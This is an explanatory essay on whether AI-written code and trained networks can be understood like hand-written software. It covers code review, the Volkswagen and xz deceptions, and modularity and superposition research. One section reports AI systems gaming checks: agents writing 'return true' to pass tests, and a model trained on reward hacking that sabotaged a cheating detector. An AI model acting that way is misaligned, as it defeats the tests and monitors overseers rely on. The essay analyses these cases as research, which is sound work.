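Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in April 2026 that AI generates 75 percent of the company's new code, up from 25 percent in 2024 (Semafor, *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated*, 2026), and that engineers approve this code (Kanchwala, *Today, 75% Of All New Code At Google Is Now AI-Generated*, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of the code that engineers merge into the company's codebase rose from a few percent in early 2025 to more than 80 percent in May 2026. Some leading engineers at Anthropic and OpenAI say that AI already writes 100 percent of their code (Nolan, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*, 2026).

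These figures depend on what people count. In 2025, Amodei said that AI was writing 90 percent of the code on many teams at Anthropic. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* estimated that AI was then writing closer to 50 percent of merged lines across the whole company. Counting lines can also overstate AI's share of the decisions, since an engineer may settle the design on one page and let a model write 5,000 lines from it.

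Engineers can't read all of this code carefully. *How the Claude Code team does code review* (Wang, 2026) reports that Anthropic's main repository received about 2,500 changes a day in May and more than 30,000 a day in September. Spending five minutes on each of 30,000 changes would take more than 300 people a full eight-hour day.

Claude writes about 90 percent of the code in the repository for Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Claude also tests each change, and several agents then search it for bugs and vote on each other's findings. Another program estimates the change's risk and, based on that, requires approval from zero, one or two people. The team wants most changes to involve at most one person, possibly the one who requested the change.

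From June to September, the number of merged changes to Claude Code more than doubled, while the share that engineers had to undo fell by more than 40 percent. That is a good sign, but engineers only undo mistakes that somebody notices, and the total number of undone changes may still have risen. If the number of merged changes had exactly doubled and the share had fallen by exactly 40 percent, engineers would have undone 20 percent more changes in total.

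Human review was often superficial before this. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* reports that only 16 percent of Anthropic's changes received substantive comments before the company introduced AI reviewers, compared with 54 percent afterwards. But an AI reviewer may share the blind spots of the model that wrote the code. In *Claude Reviewing Claude*, paddo (2026) objects that every AI reviewer in Anthropic's process is Claude. In the blogger's own logs, a second model found a serious bug in 29 of 51 changes that Claude had passed. One person's logs are weak evidence, especially if the second model mostly saw risky changes, but Echo's test also suggested that different models find different bugs.

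Practice varies a lot between companies. LeadDev, a publication for engineering managers, reports that 57 percent of organizations require people to review all AI-generated code. But in a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and managers, 47 percent of respondents worked at organizations that rely on coding agents to review what those agents wrote, as Kerner (2026) reports in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*. Only 26 percent were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. (A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.)

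Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, have better data, because they analysed records of work at 718 firms. After firms adopted AI agents, reviews took longer and contained more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers at these firms apparently do examine the code before approving it, although some of the comments may come from AI. After outages linked to AI agents in its retail business, Amazon began to require senior engineers to sign off junior engineers' AI-assisted changes, according to The Pragmatic Engineer. StrongDM, which makes security software, is at the other extreme. Two of its rules, quoted in Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?*, forbid people to write or review code.

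### What remains when nobody wrote the code

Model-generated code is still text in a language with defined rules. An engineer can read a function, test it, trace a failure to it and look up which change introduced it. At a line a second, one person could read the OpenAI team's million lines in 35 working days. The experiments on comprehension suggest that people who prompt for a short piece of code understand it nearly as well as code they wrote themselves.

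Records of reasons may even improve. Codex can access only what is in the repository, so Lopopolo's team stores its plans there, along with logs of the decisions made while carrying them out. An agent starts each task with no memory of earlier ones, so if agents can keep changing a million-line program, written text conveys more than Naur thought. But Codex also copied bad patterns, and the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up after it until they automated the clean-up. Lopopolo doesn't know whether the program's structure will hold up over several years, and the compiler in Naur's example took about ten years to decay.

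When no human reads the software, the people in charge are more likely to know too little to notice a bad decision than to face a failure that nobody can explain or fix. Stanford Law School's article predicts the second outcome, which seems too strong because people can still open the files and AI agents already diagnose many failures. Wang points out that code review also spreads knowledge of the codebase through the team, a benefit people lose when they stop reading changes. An Anthropic employee describes days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that AI has moved the main bottleneck from writing code to debugging, understanding and maintaining it, although a company that sells debugging tools commissioned the survey.

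Amodei wrote that a delivery app lets customers tip the driver because a human programmed it to. Going by figures from Amodei's own company, a model would probably write that feature today. The feature would still have a human purpose, because someone asked for it, but perhaps nobody would have a reason for the order of the suggested tip percentages or for what happens to the tip after a cancellation. If ordinary software is still easier to understand than a neural network, that must be because people can read it, regardless of who wrote it.

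### Could hand-written software pursue a purpose nobody gave it?

Code without a reason may be harmless, but the argument about AI risk concerns systems that work towards something nobody wanted. Amodei writes that training could give AI systems the ability to deceive people and an inclination to seek power "in a way that ordinary deterministic software never will". The important difference is whether a harmful purpose can arise without someone putting it there. Determinism doesn't distinguish AI from ordinary software, since a neural network is also deterministic if nobody adds random choices when running it.

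A system competently pursues a purpose if it achieves the same result in different ways as circumstances change. By this test, the delivery app doesn't pursue its customers' tips, although it keeps some of them. If an engineer corrects the refund rule, the app won't start adding a hidden fee to make up the difference.

Two well-known programs did deceive people competently, and in both cases, people had written them to do so.

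### Volkswagen's defeat device

Diesel engines produce harmful nitrogen oxides. The car's computer must sometimes sacrifice performance or efficiency to reduce them, according to a UC San Diego news release. Regulators measured emissions in a laboratory, where a driver followed a published sequence of speeds with the car's wheels on rollers. Volkswagen's software detected the test and turned the emission controls fully on. *Probabilistic genotyping code review and testing* (2022) reports that the cars emitted up to 40 times as much in normal driving.

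Researchers at West Virginia University exposed the difference without reading any code, by driving cars on ordinary roads with portable instruments on board. In 2014 they reported that a Volkswagen Jetta had emitted 15 to 35 times the legal limit and a Passat 5 to 20 times, although both had met the limit in the laboratory. Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

Contag, Li and colleagues then found the mechanism in the firmware, the software inside the engine's computer (*How They Did It*, 2017). They obtained copies from Volkswagen's maintenance website and from forums for car enthusiasts. The code compared the distance the car had travelled, second by second, with stored curves that matched official test cycles, and treated a test as under way as long as the car stayed close to one of them. This check was named the "acoustic condition" in the code, as if it controlled engine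 noise. Using a tool that searched for such code automatically, Contag and colleagues checked about 900 firmware versions and found a possible defeat device in more than 400, spanning eight years.

The code for comparing curves could have had an innocent use. Carmakers switched it on by entering parameters, and those numbers were the main evidence of its purpose. An analyst had to know the official tests to recognize the numbers.

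Regulators can classify software as a defeat device without settling what its programmers intended. *Imposing Regulation on Advanced Algorithms* (2020) quotes the American definition, which depends on whether the software makes emission controls less effective in conditions that drivers can normally expect. Carmakers must describe and justify such software when they apply for approval, so the law requires a record of reasons.

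*Facets of Software Doping* (2018) proposes a test of behaviour that also ignores intentions. If a car is driven almost as in the official test, its emissions should be almost the same. For a program *P*, a test input *i* and any other input *i*′, one can write this as

if *d*(*i*, *i*′) ≤ κ, then *D*(*P*(*i*), *P*(*i*′)) ≤ ε,

where *d* measures how different the driving is, *D* measures how different the emissions are, and κ and ε are the differences people consider reasonable. Suppose a driver follows the official test but goes 2 km/h faster throughout. If emissions jump to ten times the level, something in the software has probably switched. The condition resembles local robustness in neural networks, and it has a similar weakness, because a cheat that allows a wide enough margin around the test would pass.

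### The xz backdoor

In March 2024, the software engineer Andres Freund was running speed tests when he noticed that logins over SSH, the usual way to reach a remote Linux machine, were using too much processor time and taking about half a second too long. A tool that checks how programs use memory had also reported odd errors. Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, traced both problems to xz, a widely used data compression package. Someone had hidden code in it that would have let an attacker run commands on other people's machines.

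The attacker, using the name Jia Tan, had spent about two years gaining the trust of the project's overworked maintainer, while other accounts pressed the maintainer to share control. bad.technology's *XZ Utils Backdoor* explains that the malicious code was hidden in binary files that looked like test data, so reviewers comparing versions of the source code were unlikely to notice it. One part was only in the archives that Linux distributions download, not in the public repository.

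Having an author to ask helps only if the author is honest. Jia Tan had a reason for every line and left a record of each change, but the records were false. Jia Tan was also available to answer questions, and when the memory errors appeared, discussed them with other developers and released supposed fixes that kept the backdoor.

People discovered both deceptions by measuring what the software did, and they read the code to explain it only once they were suspicious. This counts against step 3 of the argument about AI, in which inspection settles what written software will do. But these purposes had human authors, so the cases don't contradict Amodei's claim that such purposes won't develop on their own. (They are also only the cases that somebody noticed.)

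### Why accidents rarely add up to a purpose

Volkswagen's software needed at least three parts that worked together: one to recognize the test, one to turn the emissions controls up during it, and one to turn them down afterwards. If each part had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of arising from a programmer's mistake, all three would arise together in one program in a billion. These numbers are invented, and real mistakes are not independent, but the chance that a deception arose by mistake shrinks quickly as it needs more parts.

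Training can develop a network's parts gradually. A small change to the weights that improves the score tends to stay, and later changes build on it. After many such steps, the network may contain parts that work together very well, whether or not anyone wanted the result.

Mistakes in hand-written software can have spectacular effects without serving any purpose. In 2011, the biologist Michael Eisen noticed that two sellers on Amazon were asking millions of dollars for a textbook about flies. One seller kept resetting its price to 0.9983 times the other's, and the other kept resetting its price to 1.270589 times the first's. Each round of updates raised both prices by about 27 percent, and the higher one reached $23.7 million before someone intervened. Neither seller could have gained, because nobody would pay such a price.

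### Purposes from markets, companies and search programs

Simple rules in a market can also lead to a result that does benefit someone. Suppose two delivery apps each have a rule to match any cut in the other's fees within a minute. Neither can win customers by cutting its fees, so fees stay high, as if the companies had agreed on them. In "Competition in Pricing Algorithms" (2023), Zach Brown and Alexander MacKay showed that simple pricing rules can keep prices above the competitive level without collusion.

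A company can shape its own software through a process similar to training. Suppose the delivery company repeatedly shows customers several versions of the tipping screen and keeps the one that brings in the most money. After 30 rounds, the screen might preselect a 25 percent tip and show "no tip" in pale grey, even though nobody set out to mislead customers.

So competent behaviour in ordinary software doesn't always have an author. But here the people who keep adjusting the software direct its behaviour. If they stop, the screen stays as it is, and no new trick replaces the old one when a regulator bans it. A trained model can try another route during a single task without any change to its weights. The objection is stronger if it treats the company and its software as one system, because that system can adapt.

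Programmers can also write software that searches for its own methods. In 2013, Tom Murphy published a program that learned to play Nintendo games without a neural network. It analysed a recording of a person playing, picked out numbers in the game's memory that tended to rise, and tried button presses to make them rise further. In Tetris, when it was about to lose, it paused the game and left it paused. Nobody had given it an instruction to do this, and it wasn't what Murphy wanted.

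Amodei's claim is too broad, because conventional software that contains a search can competently pursue an unintended goal. But Murphy could explain the result easily, since the program kept an explicit list of the numbers it was trying to increase. Soares says engineers can't find such a list in a neural network. It is more plausible to claim only that hand-written code is very unlikely to develop a purpose of its own without a search or some process of selection, and that if it contains a search, people can usually read what it is searching for.

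### Evidence of unintended goals in trained models

In 2025, Amodei wrote that nobody had solid evidence of AI deception and power-seeking in truly real-world conditions, only experiments with somewhat artificial training. In one experiment, a team planted a flaw in a model, such as a tendency to exploit a loophole, and several other teams found it, some with interpretability tools. That is encouraging, but people had put the flaw there on purpose, as they had in Volkswagen's firmware.

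Later that year, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an unplanted case in "Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL". They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on real programming tasks where cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to do harmful things that nobody had trained it to do. When they asked it to help write a program to detect such cheating, it tried to sabotage the work 12 percent of the time. When they told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in this setting, most of the other bad behaviour disappeared.

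The documents made this experiment somewhat artificial, but agents also cheat in ordinary work. At StrongDM, agents wrote `return true`, which passed the tests but did nothing useful. In response, the company hid its test scenarios from them. These examples also make trained models harder to separate from ordinary software, because a model with an unintended goal can write that goal into code that people then run as a conventional program.

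Sceptics doubt that such incidents reveal lasting goals. In "Lessons from a Chimp" (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared research on AI scheming with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argued that researchers in both fields relied too much on anecdotes, often lacked proper controls and were too quick to describe behaviour in human terms. The criticism applies less to MacDiarmid's study, which compared different ways of training the model and counted how often it misbehaved.

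Alexander Hägele and colleagues measured directly how consistent models' errors are, in "The Hot Mess of AI" (2026). They divided the average squared error into two parts,

error = bias² + variance,

and called the share that comes from variance *incoherence*. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an error of 16, all of it from bias, as if something steadily pulled it the wrong way. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half also has an error of 16, but all of it comes from variance. Hägele and colleagues found that the longer models reasoned or acted, the more incoherent their errors became. In several settings, larger models were more incoherent than smaller ones.

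This is evidence that many of the models' failures are undirected, like most bugs. But many of the tasks were benchmarks with a right answer, which give a model little opportunity to pursue anything else. A model can also vary its actions while working towards the same result, and a measure of that variation could wrongly count it as noise.

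## Modularity and locality in code and in trained weights

Tom Murphy only had to read one list to explain why his program paused Tetris. Engineers can explain a program of millions of lines this easily only if they can find the relevant part and safely ignore the rest. A system has *modularity* if there are few connections between its parts. A behaviour has *locality* if it depends on a part small enough to find and read.

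A program can have modularity without locality. Suppose the delivery app sends each price through a discount module and then a tax module, passing only an amount in whole cents between them. The discount module takes 5 percent off a €9.10 meal and rounds the result from €8.645 to €8.65. The tax module adds 10 percent and rounds €9.515 to €9.52. A customer who rounds only at the end gets €9.51. Neither module contains a mistake, and nobody can explain the extra cent by reading only one of them. If prices went through twelve such modules, an engineer might have to read all twelve to explain such a difference.

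A program can also have locality without modularity. In a 20,000-line program where every function can change every variable, one line might display "Your driver is nearby" when the driver's distance falls below 200 metres. An engineer can find that line with a text search. The behaviour stays local as long as only one function happens to change the distance, but the program allows a programmer to add other functions that change it.

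### Hiding the decisions that are likely to change

Early advice on modular programming included little about where to put the boundaries between modules. In *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, Parnas (1972) compared two ways of dividing an indexing program. For each line of text, such as "cats chase mice", the program repeatedly moves the first word to the end to also produce "chase mice cats" and "mice cats chase". It then prints all versions of all the lines in alphabetical order, so that a reader can look up a line by any of its words.

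Most programmers would have made each step a module: read the lines, shift the words, sort, print. All of these modules work directly on the same tables in memory. Parnas instead gave each module a design decision to hide from the others. For example, only one module knows how the program stores lines, and the others have to call its functions to get a character. Parnas listed five decisions that programmers might later want to change:

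| Decision that changes | Modules affected if divided by steps | Modules affected if divided by decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Format of the input | Input | Input |
| Keeping all lines in memory | All | Line storage |
| Packing four characters into each memory word | All | Line storage |
| Keeping an index of the shifted lines instead of storing them in full | Shifting, sorting, output | Shifting |
| Sorting everything once, in advance | Sorting, output | Sorting |

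Parnas called this principle *information hiding*. It depends on guessing correctly what will change. Parnas's own design specified the order in which other modules would receive the shifted lines, a flaw that ruled out a simpler version that produced them in alphabetical order from the start. (By Hyrum's law, programmers might have relied on the order even if it had not been specified.) The evidence was also thin, because a good programmer could write the whole index program in a week or two, and Parnas said it was his subjective judgment that his version was easier to understand.

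Parnas also pointed out that both versions could produce identical machine code. Modularity in this sense is a property of the source code, and the running program may not have it.

### Nearly decomposable systems

Ten years earlier, Herbert Simon, who studied economics and organizations, had described a kind of modularity that doesn't require a designer. He imagined a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, well-insulated rooms, and thin partitions that divide each room into cubicles. If the cubicles start at different temperatures, those within a room are about equally warm after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After a few days, the whole building is at one temperature.

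Simon called such a system *nearly decomposable*. Each part behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends only on their aggregate behavior in the long run. This is why one thermometer per room is enough to predict how the building's temperature will even out.

Teams of engineers are often largely separate in this way, since people talk mostly to their own team. In software, however, a wrong number that passes through a narrow interface can do as much damage as one inside the module, whereas heat that leaks through a good wall has only a small effect. At Cloudflare, a single oversized file took down sites all over the world.

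### Measuring how far a change can spread

*Propagation cost* measures how tightly a program's files or modules depend on each other. It is the share of ordered pairs of modules in which a change to one can reach the other, directly or through others, counting each module with itself. For *n* modules,

propagation cost = (number of pairs a change can connect) / *n*².

Suppose module A uses B, B uses C, and so on up to F. A change to F can reach all six modules, a change to E can reach five, and so on down to A, where a change affects only A. The propagation cost is therefore 6 + 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 21 of 36 pairs, or 58 percent. If engineers remove the link between C and D, two chains of three remain, each with 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 pairs, and the propagation cost falls to 12 of 36, or 33 percent. If they instead make F use A, the modules form a circle, so a change to any module can reach all six,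 and the propagation cost rises to 100 percent.

In *Exploring the Structure of Complex Software Designs* (2005), MacCormack, Rusnak and Baldwin used this measure to compare Linux with Mozilla, the web browser whose code Netscape had made public in 1998. The propagation cost was about 17 percent for the first version of Mozilla and about 6 percent for a version of Linux of similar size. Mozilla's developers then redesigned the browser to make it more modular, which cut the figure to just under 3 percent. Engineers can therefore make a large, tangled program much more modular.

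The improvement may not last. *How maintainable is the Firefox codebase?* (Almossawi, 2013) examined 23 releases of Firefox, Mozilla's successor, and found that propagation cost rose from 4 percent in version 1.0 to 24 percent in version 5.0, then levelled off. In an average release, a change to one file could directly affect about 10 files and indirectly affect about 2,300.

A newer study, *Understanding Architectural Complexity, Maintenance Burden, and Developer Sentiment* (Cai, He and colleagues, 2025), examined 1,252 Java and C++ projects at Google. In projects with a higher propagation cost, a larger share of code changes and coding time went to fixing bugs rather than adding features. This fits the idea that tangled code is harder to change safely, but the study measured structure on only one date, and older projects might simply have both more tangled code and more users reporting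 bugs. The study found no significant relationship for another measure of modularity, decoupling level.

Propagation cost overstates how much engineers have to read, because most changes to a file don't alter anything that other files rely on. It also misses some connections. *Concept-centric Software Development* (2023) notes that such measures count only explicit dependencies, and that programmers can make a program look less connected by copying code, which is usually a bad idea. If two modules each have a copy of the refund rule, the measure counts them as independent, but an engineer who corrects one copy has to know about the other.

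### Where code breaks locality

Shared state, meaning data that several parts of a program can change, often connects modules that never call each other. For example, a C program has a setting for how numbers are written. A module that prints German receipts might change this setting to show prices with a decimal comma. If a payment module then reads the text "12.50" with a standard C function, the function stops at the decimal point and returns 12. The customer pays 50 cents too little, although neither module's code looks wrong.

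Code can also lose locality when it depends on timing, as in the race between two tips for the same driver, or on unstated facts, as in the sales report that assumed a 10 percent discount. Engineers who read only the relevant module can therefore be wrong about the code, so networks differ from code partly in degree.

### Several features in the same neurons

*Superposition* is a large part of why networks are hard to divide. A network in superposition represents more features than it has neurons, so features share neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) demonstrates this in very small networks. It treats each feature as a direction, that is, a particular pattern of activity across the neurons.

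Suppose a network has only two neurons but has to record three features of a text: whether it is in French, mentions a price, or names a person. Training might give them these patterns, which point in three directions 120 degrees apart:

| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| French | 1 | 0 |
| Price | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Person | −0.5 | −0.87 |

To read a feature, the network multiplies each neuron's activity by the corresponding number in that feature's row, adds the results, and replaces a negative total with zero. If the text is only in French, the activity is (1, 0). The totals are 1 for French and −0.5 for each of the others, so the network correctly reads 1, 0 and 0.

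If the text is in French and mentions a price, the network adds the two patterns and gets (0.5, 0.87). It then reads both features at half strength. If all three features are present, the patterns cancel and the network reads none of them.

These errors matter little if the features are rare. If each of the three appears independently in 1 percent of texts, two or more appear in only about 1 text in 3,400. A network that gave each neuron its own feature would have no neuron left for the third, so it would miss that feature in 1 text in 100. Training therefore tends to make features share neurons. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) describes how such toy networks pack more features into the same neurons as the features become rarer.

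Sharing destroys locality at the level of neurons, so no neuron in the example represents only French. Switching off neuron 1 stops the network from detecting French, but it also lowers the readings for prices and people to 0.75.

Ordinary programs also store several things in one place. Parnas's index, for example, packs four characters into each memory word. A program can extract each character exactly, whatever the other three are, whereas in superposition the value recovered for one feature depends on which others are present. Real networks have thousands of neurons per layer, so they have room for many directions that barely interfere with each other. It is still uncertain how closely large language models resemble the toy networks.

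### How modular trained networks are

Networks can have some modularity even if single neurons have mixed roles. Researchers first looked for it in the connections between neurons. *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020) divided small image classifiers into groups of neurons, measured how strongly the groups were connected, and compared the results with those for the same networks with randomly shuffled weights. Every network trained on pictures of clothes divided more cleanly than all 320 shuffled versions, but only 1 in 10 of those trained on colour photographs did. Even the trained networks were "still rather monolithic in an absolute sense". *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints* (2021) found that groups of neurons with few connections between them don't necessarily specialize. They did so only when those connections were extremely few.

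Newer studies look at what neurons do. In *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026), Han, Andreas and colleagues gave six language models 46 tasks in four areas: language, formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and code), physical reasoning and social reasoning. For each task, they estimated which 0.1 percent of neurons mattered most. Two tasks in the same area shared 12.9 percent of these neurons on average, compared with 3.0 percent for tasks in different areas.

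They then replaced the activity of one task's neurons with values from a version of the problem with a different answer. Accuracy on other tasks in the same area fell by 25.9 percent on average, and accuracy in other areas by 2.5 percent. Nobody designed this division, and it isn't very sharp, since even two tasks in the same area had mostly different important neurons. *Weight Patching* (2026) similarly found little overlap between the neurons that matter for different kinds of instructions, such as limits on an answer's length or format.

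In *Decodable But Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) found a limit to this modularity in three smaller models. They measured how active each of 939,008 neurons was on questions about four subject areas, including biomedicine and the humanities. No neuron had more than 60 percent of its activity in one area. But when they compared English, Spanish, Chinese and program code, about 1 percent of neurons passed that threshold.

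Switching off the neurons for one language mainly affected that language. In Mistral-7B, switching off the 2 percent of neurons most specific to Chinese raised the average error on Chinese text by 8.58 more than switching off equally many random neurons did. Since the error is −log *p*, the model typically gave the correct next token a probability about 5,300 times lower. On English text, the difference was about 1 percent.

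The studies may disagree about subjects such as biology and history because Han and colleagues used larger models, or because they asked which neurons affect an answer, while Armstrong and colleagues asked which are active. A network could also have separate neurons for different kinds of reasoning but not for different subjects.

Neither result gives engineers much locality. Two percent of the neurons in Mistral-7B is about 9,000, scattered among the others, and finding them doesn't explain how they process Chinese. The boundaries can also mislead a developer who wants to stop a model from programming by removing the neurons most specific to code. When Armstrong and colleagues switched off those neurons, the models' scores on mathematical word problems fell by 16 to 24 percentage points more than when they switched off random neurons.

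### Training networks that are easier to divide

Developers can also try to build modularity or locality into a network during training. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small language models on Python code, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 remained nonzero. Each neuron therefore had only a few connections for a person to follow.

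The researchers tested the models on 20 tasks that each required a simple choice, such as whether to end a piece of text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they looked for the smallest *circuit*, or set of connected parts, that could do the task with everything else frozen at its average activity. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

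The circuit for quotation marks needs only nine connections. An early layer has one neuron that detects any opening quotation mark and another that is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, the model uses the first signal to find the opening mark and copies the second to the end of the text, where that signal determines the closing mark. Removing the circuit's parts from the full model made it much worse at the task, so the model relied on this circuit.

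Another circuit determines whether the model closes a Python list with one bracket or two. It detects opening brackets and averages them over all the tokens so far. With two opening brackets in 10 tokens the average is 0.2, and with one it is 0.1. But two in 40 tokens give only 0.05, so the model should close a long nested list with one bracket, as if it were flat. Gao and colleagues predicted this mistake from the circuit, and the full model made it, as did ordinary models of similar ability. They learned something new about the network's behaviour by reading part of it, much as an engineer might by reading a function.

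*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that people can state what a substantial fraction of the individual nonzero weights in weight-sparse models mean, far more than in ordinary models.

But Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as ordinary models of the same ability. In a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the predictions worse. A wider model with the same number of nonzero weights had smaller circuits and made better predictions, but the researchers struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. DeepSeek-V3 has several thousand times as many. The researchers also studied only three circuits by hand, which they picked for looking simple, and each took about a day. The bracket circuit's six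 main channels have 283 connections to the rest of the network, so the circuit would have been hard to find without knowing which task to look for.

Modularity alone seems to reduce performance much less. *EMO* (2026) describes a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each token passes through only a few of many smaller networks called experts. In an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, neighbouring words can go to completely different experts. EMO's developers restricted each document's tokens to a shared pool of experts during training, and groups of experts came to specialize in subjects. A small group still works well without the others, and the complete model performs as well as a standard one. But each expert is an ordinary dense network, so the developers can tell which experts handle a subject but still can't read how they do it.

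### Whether the difference is one of kind

Programmers decide on boundaries in advance, and tools enforce many of them. If a Java programmer marks a variable as private, the compiler rejects code in other classes that uses it directly. The operating system and processor together stop one program from writing to another's memory. These barriers work for every input, including untested ones. But not every boundary is enforced, and a stray pointer in C can overwrite another module's data in the same program. The barriers also block only the kinds of access that someone thought to forbid.

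Nothing enforces the boundaries inside an ordinary trained network. Researchers find them by testing particular tasks, and the same neurons may play a different role on another prompt. Every layer also reads from and adds to the same list of numbers for each token, rather like a program in which every function can change every variable. Further training can move the boundaries, because it rewards lower error, not weights that people could easily change later.

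Trained networks can also have enforced boundaries, so the difference from code isn't quite one of kind. A weight fixed at zero blocks its connection whatever the input, and developers can keep whole networks separate and let them exchange only text, which other software can check. Networks can have readable parts too, but nobody has yet given the most capable ones both readable parts and enforced boundaries.

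Programmers faced a milder version of the same trade-off. Parnas warned that his modular design would run slowly if every request for a character required a separate function call, and he proposed tools that would merge the functions afterwards. Compilers now do this, so people can edit modular source code and run a fast binary. Nobody has a comparable tool for turning a readable sparse network into an efficient dense one. Gao and colleagues tried to connect the two by training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with translations between their activity at each layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activity, the dense model became much more likely to choose the other mark. A similar experiment with colons at the ends of lines worked less well.
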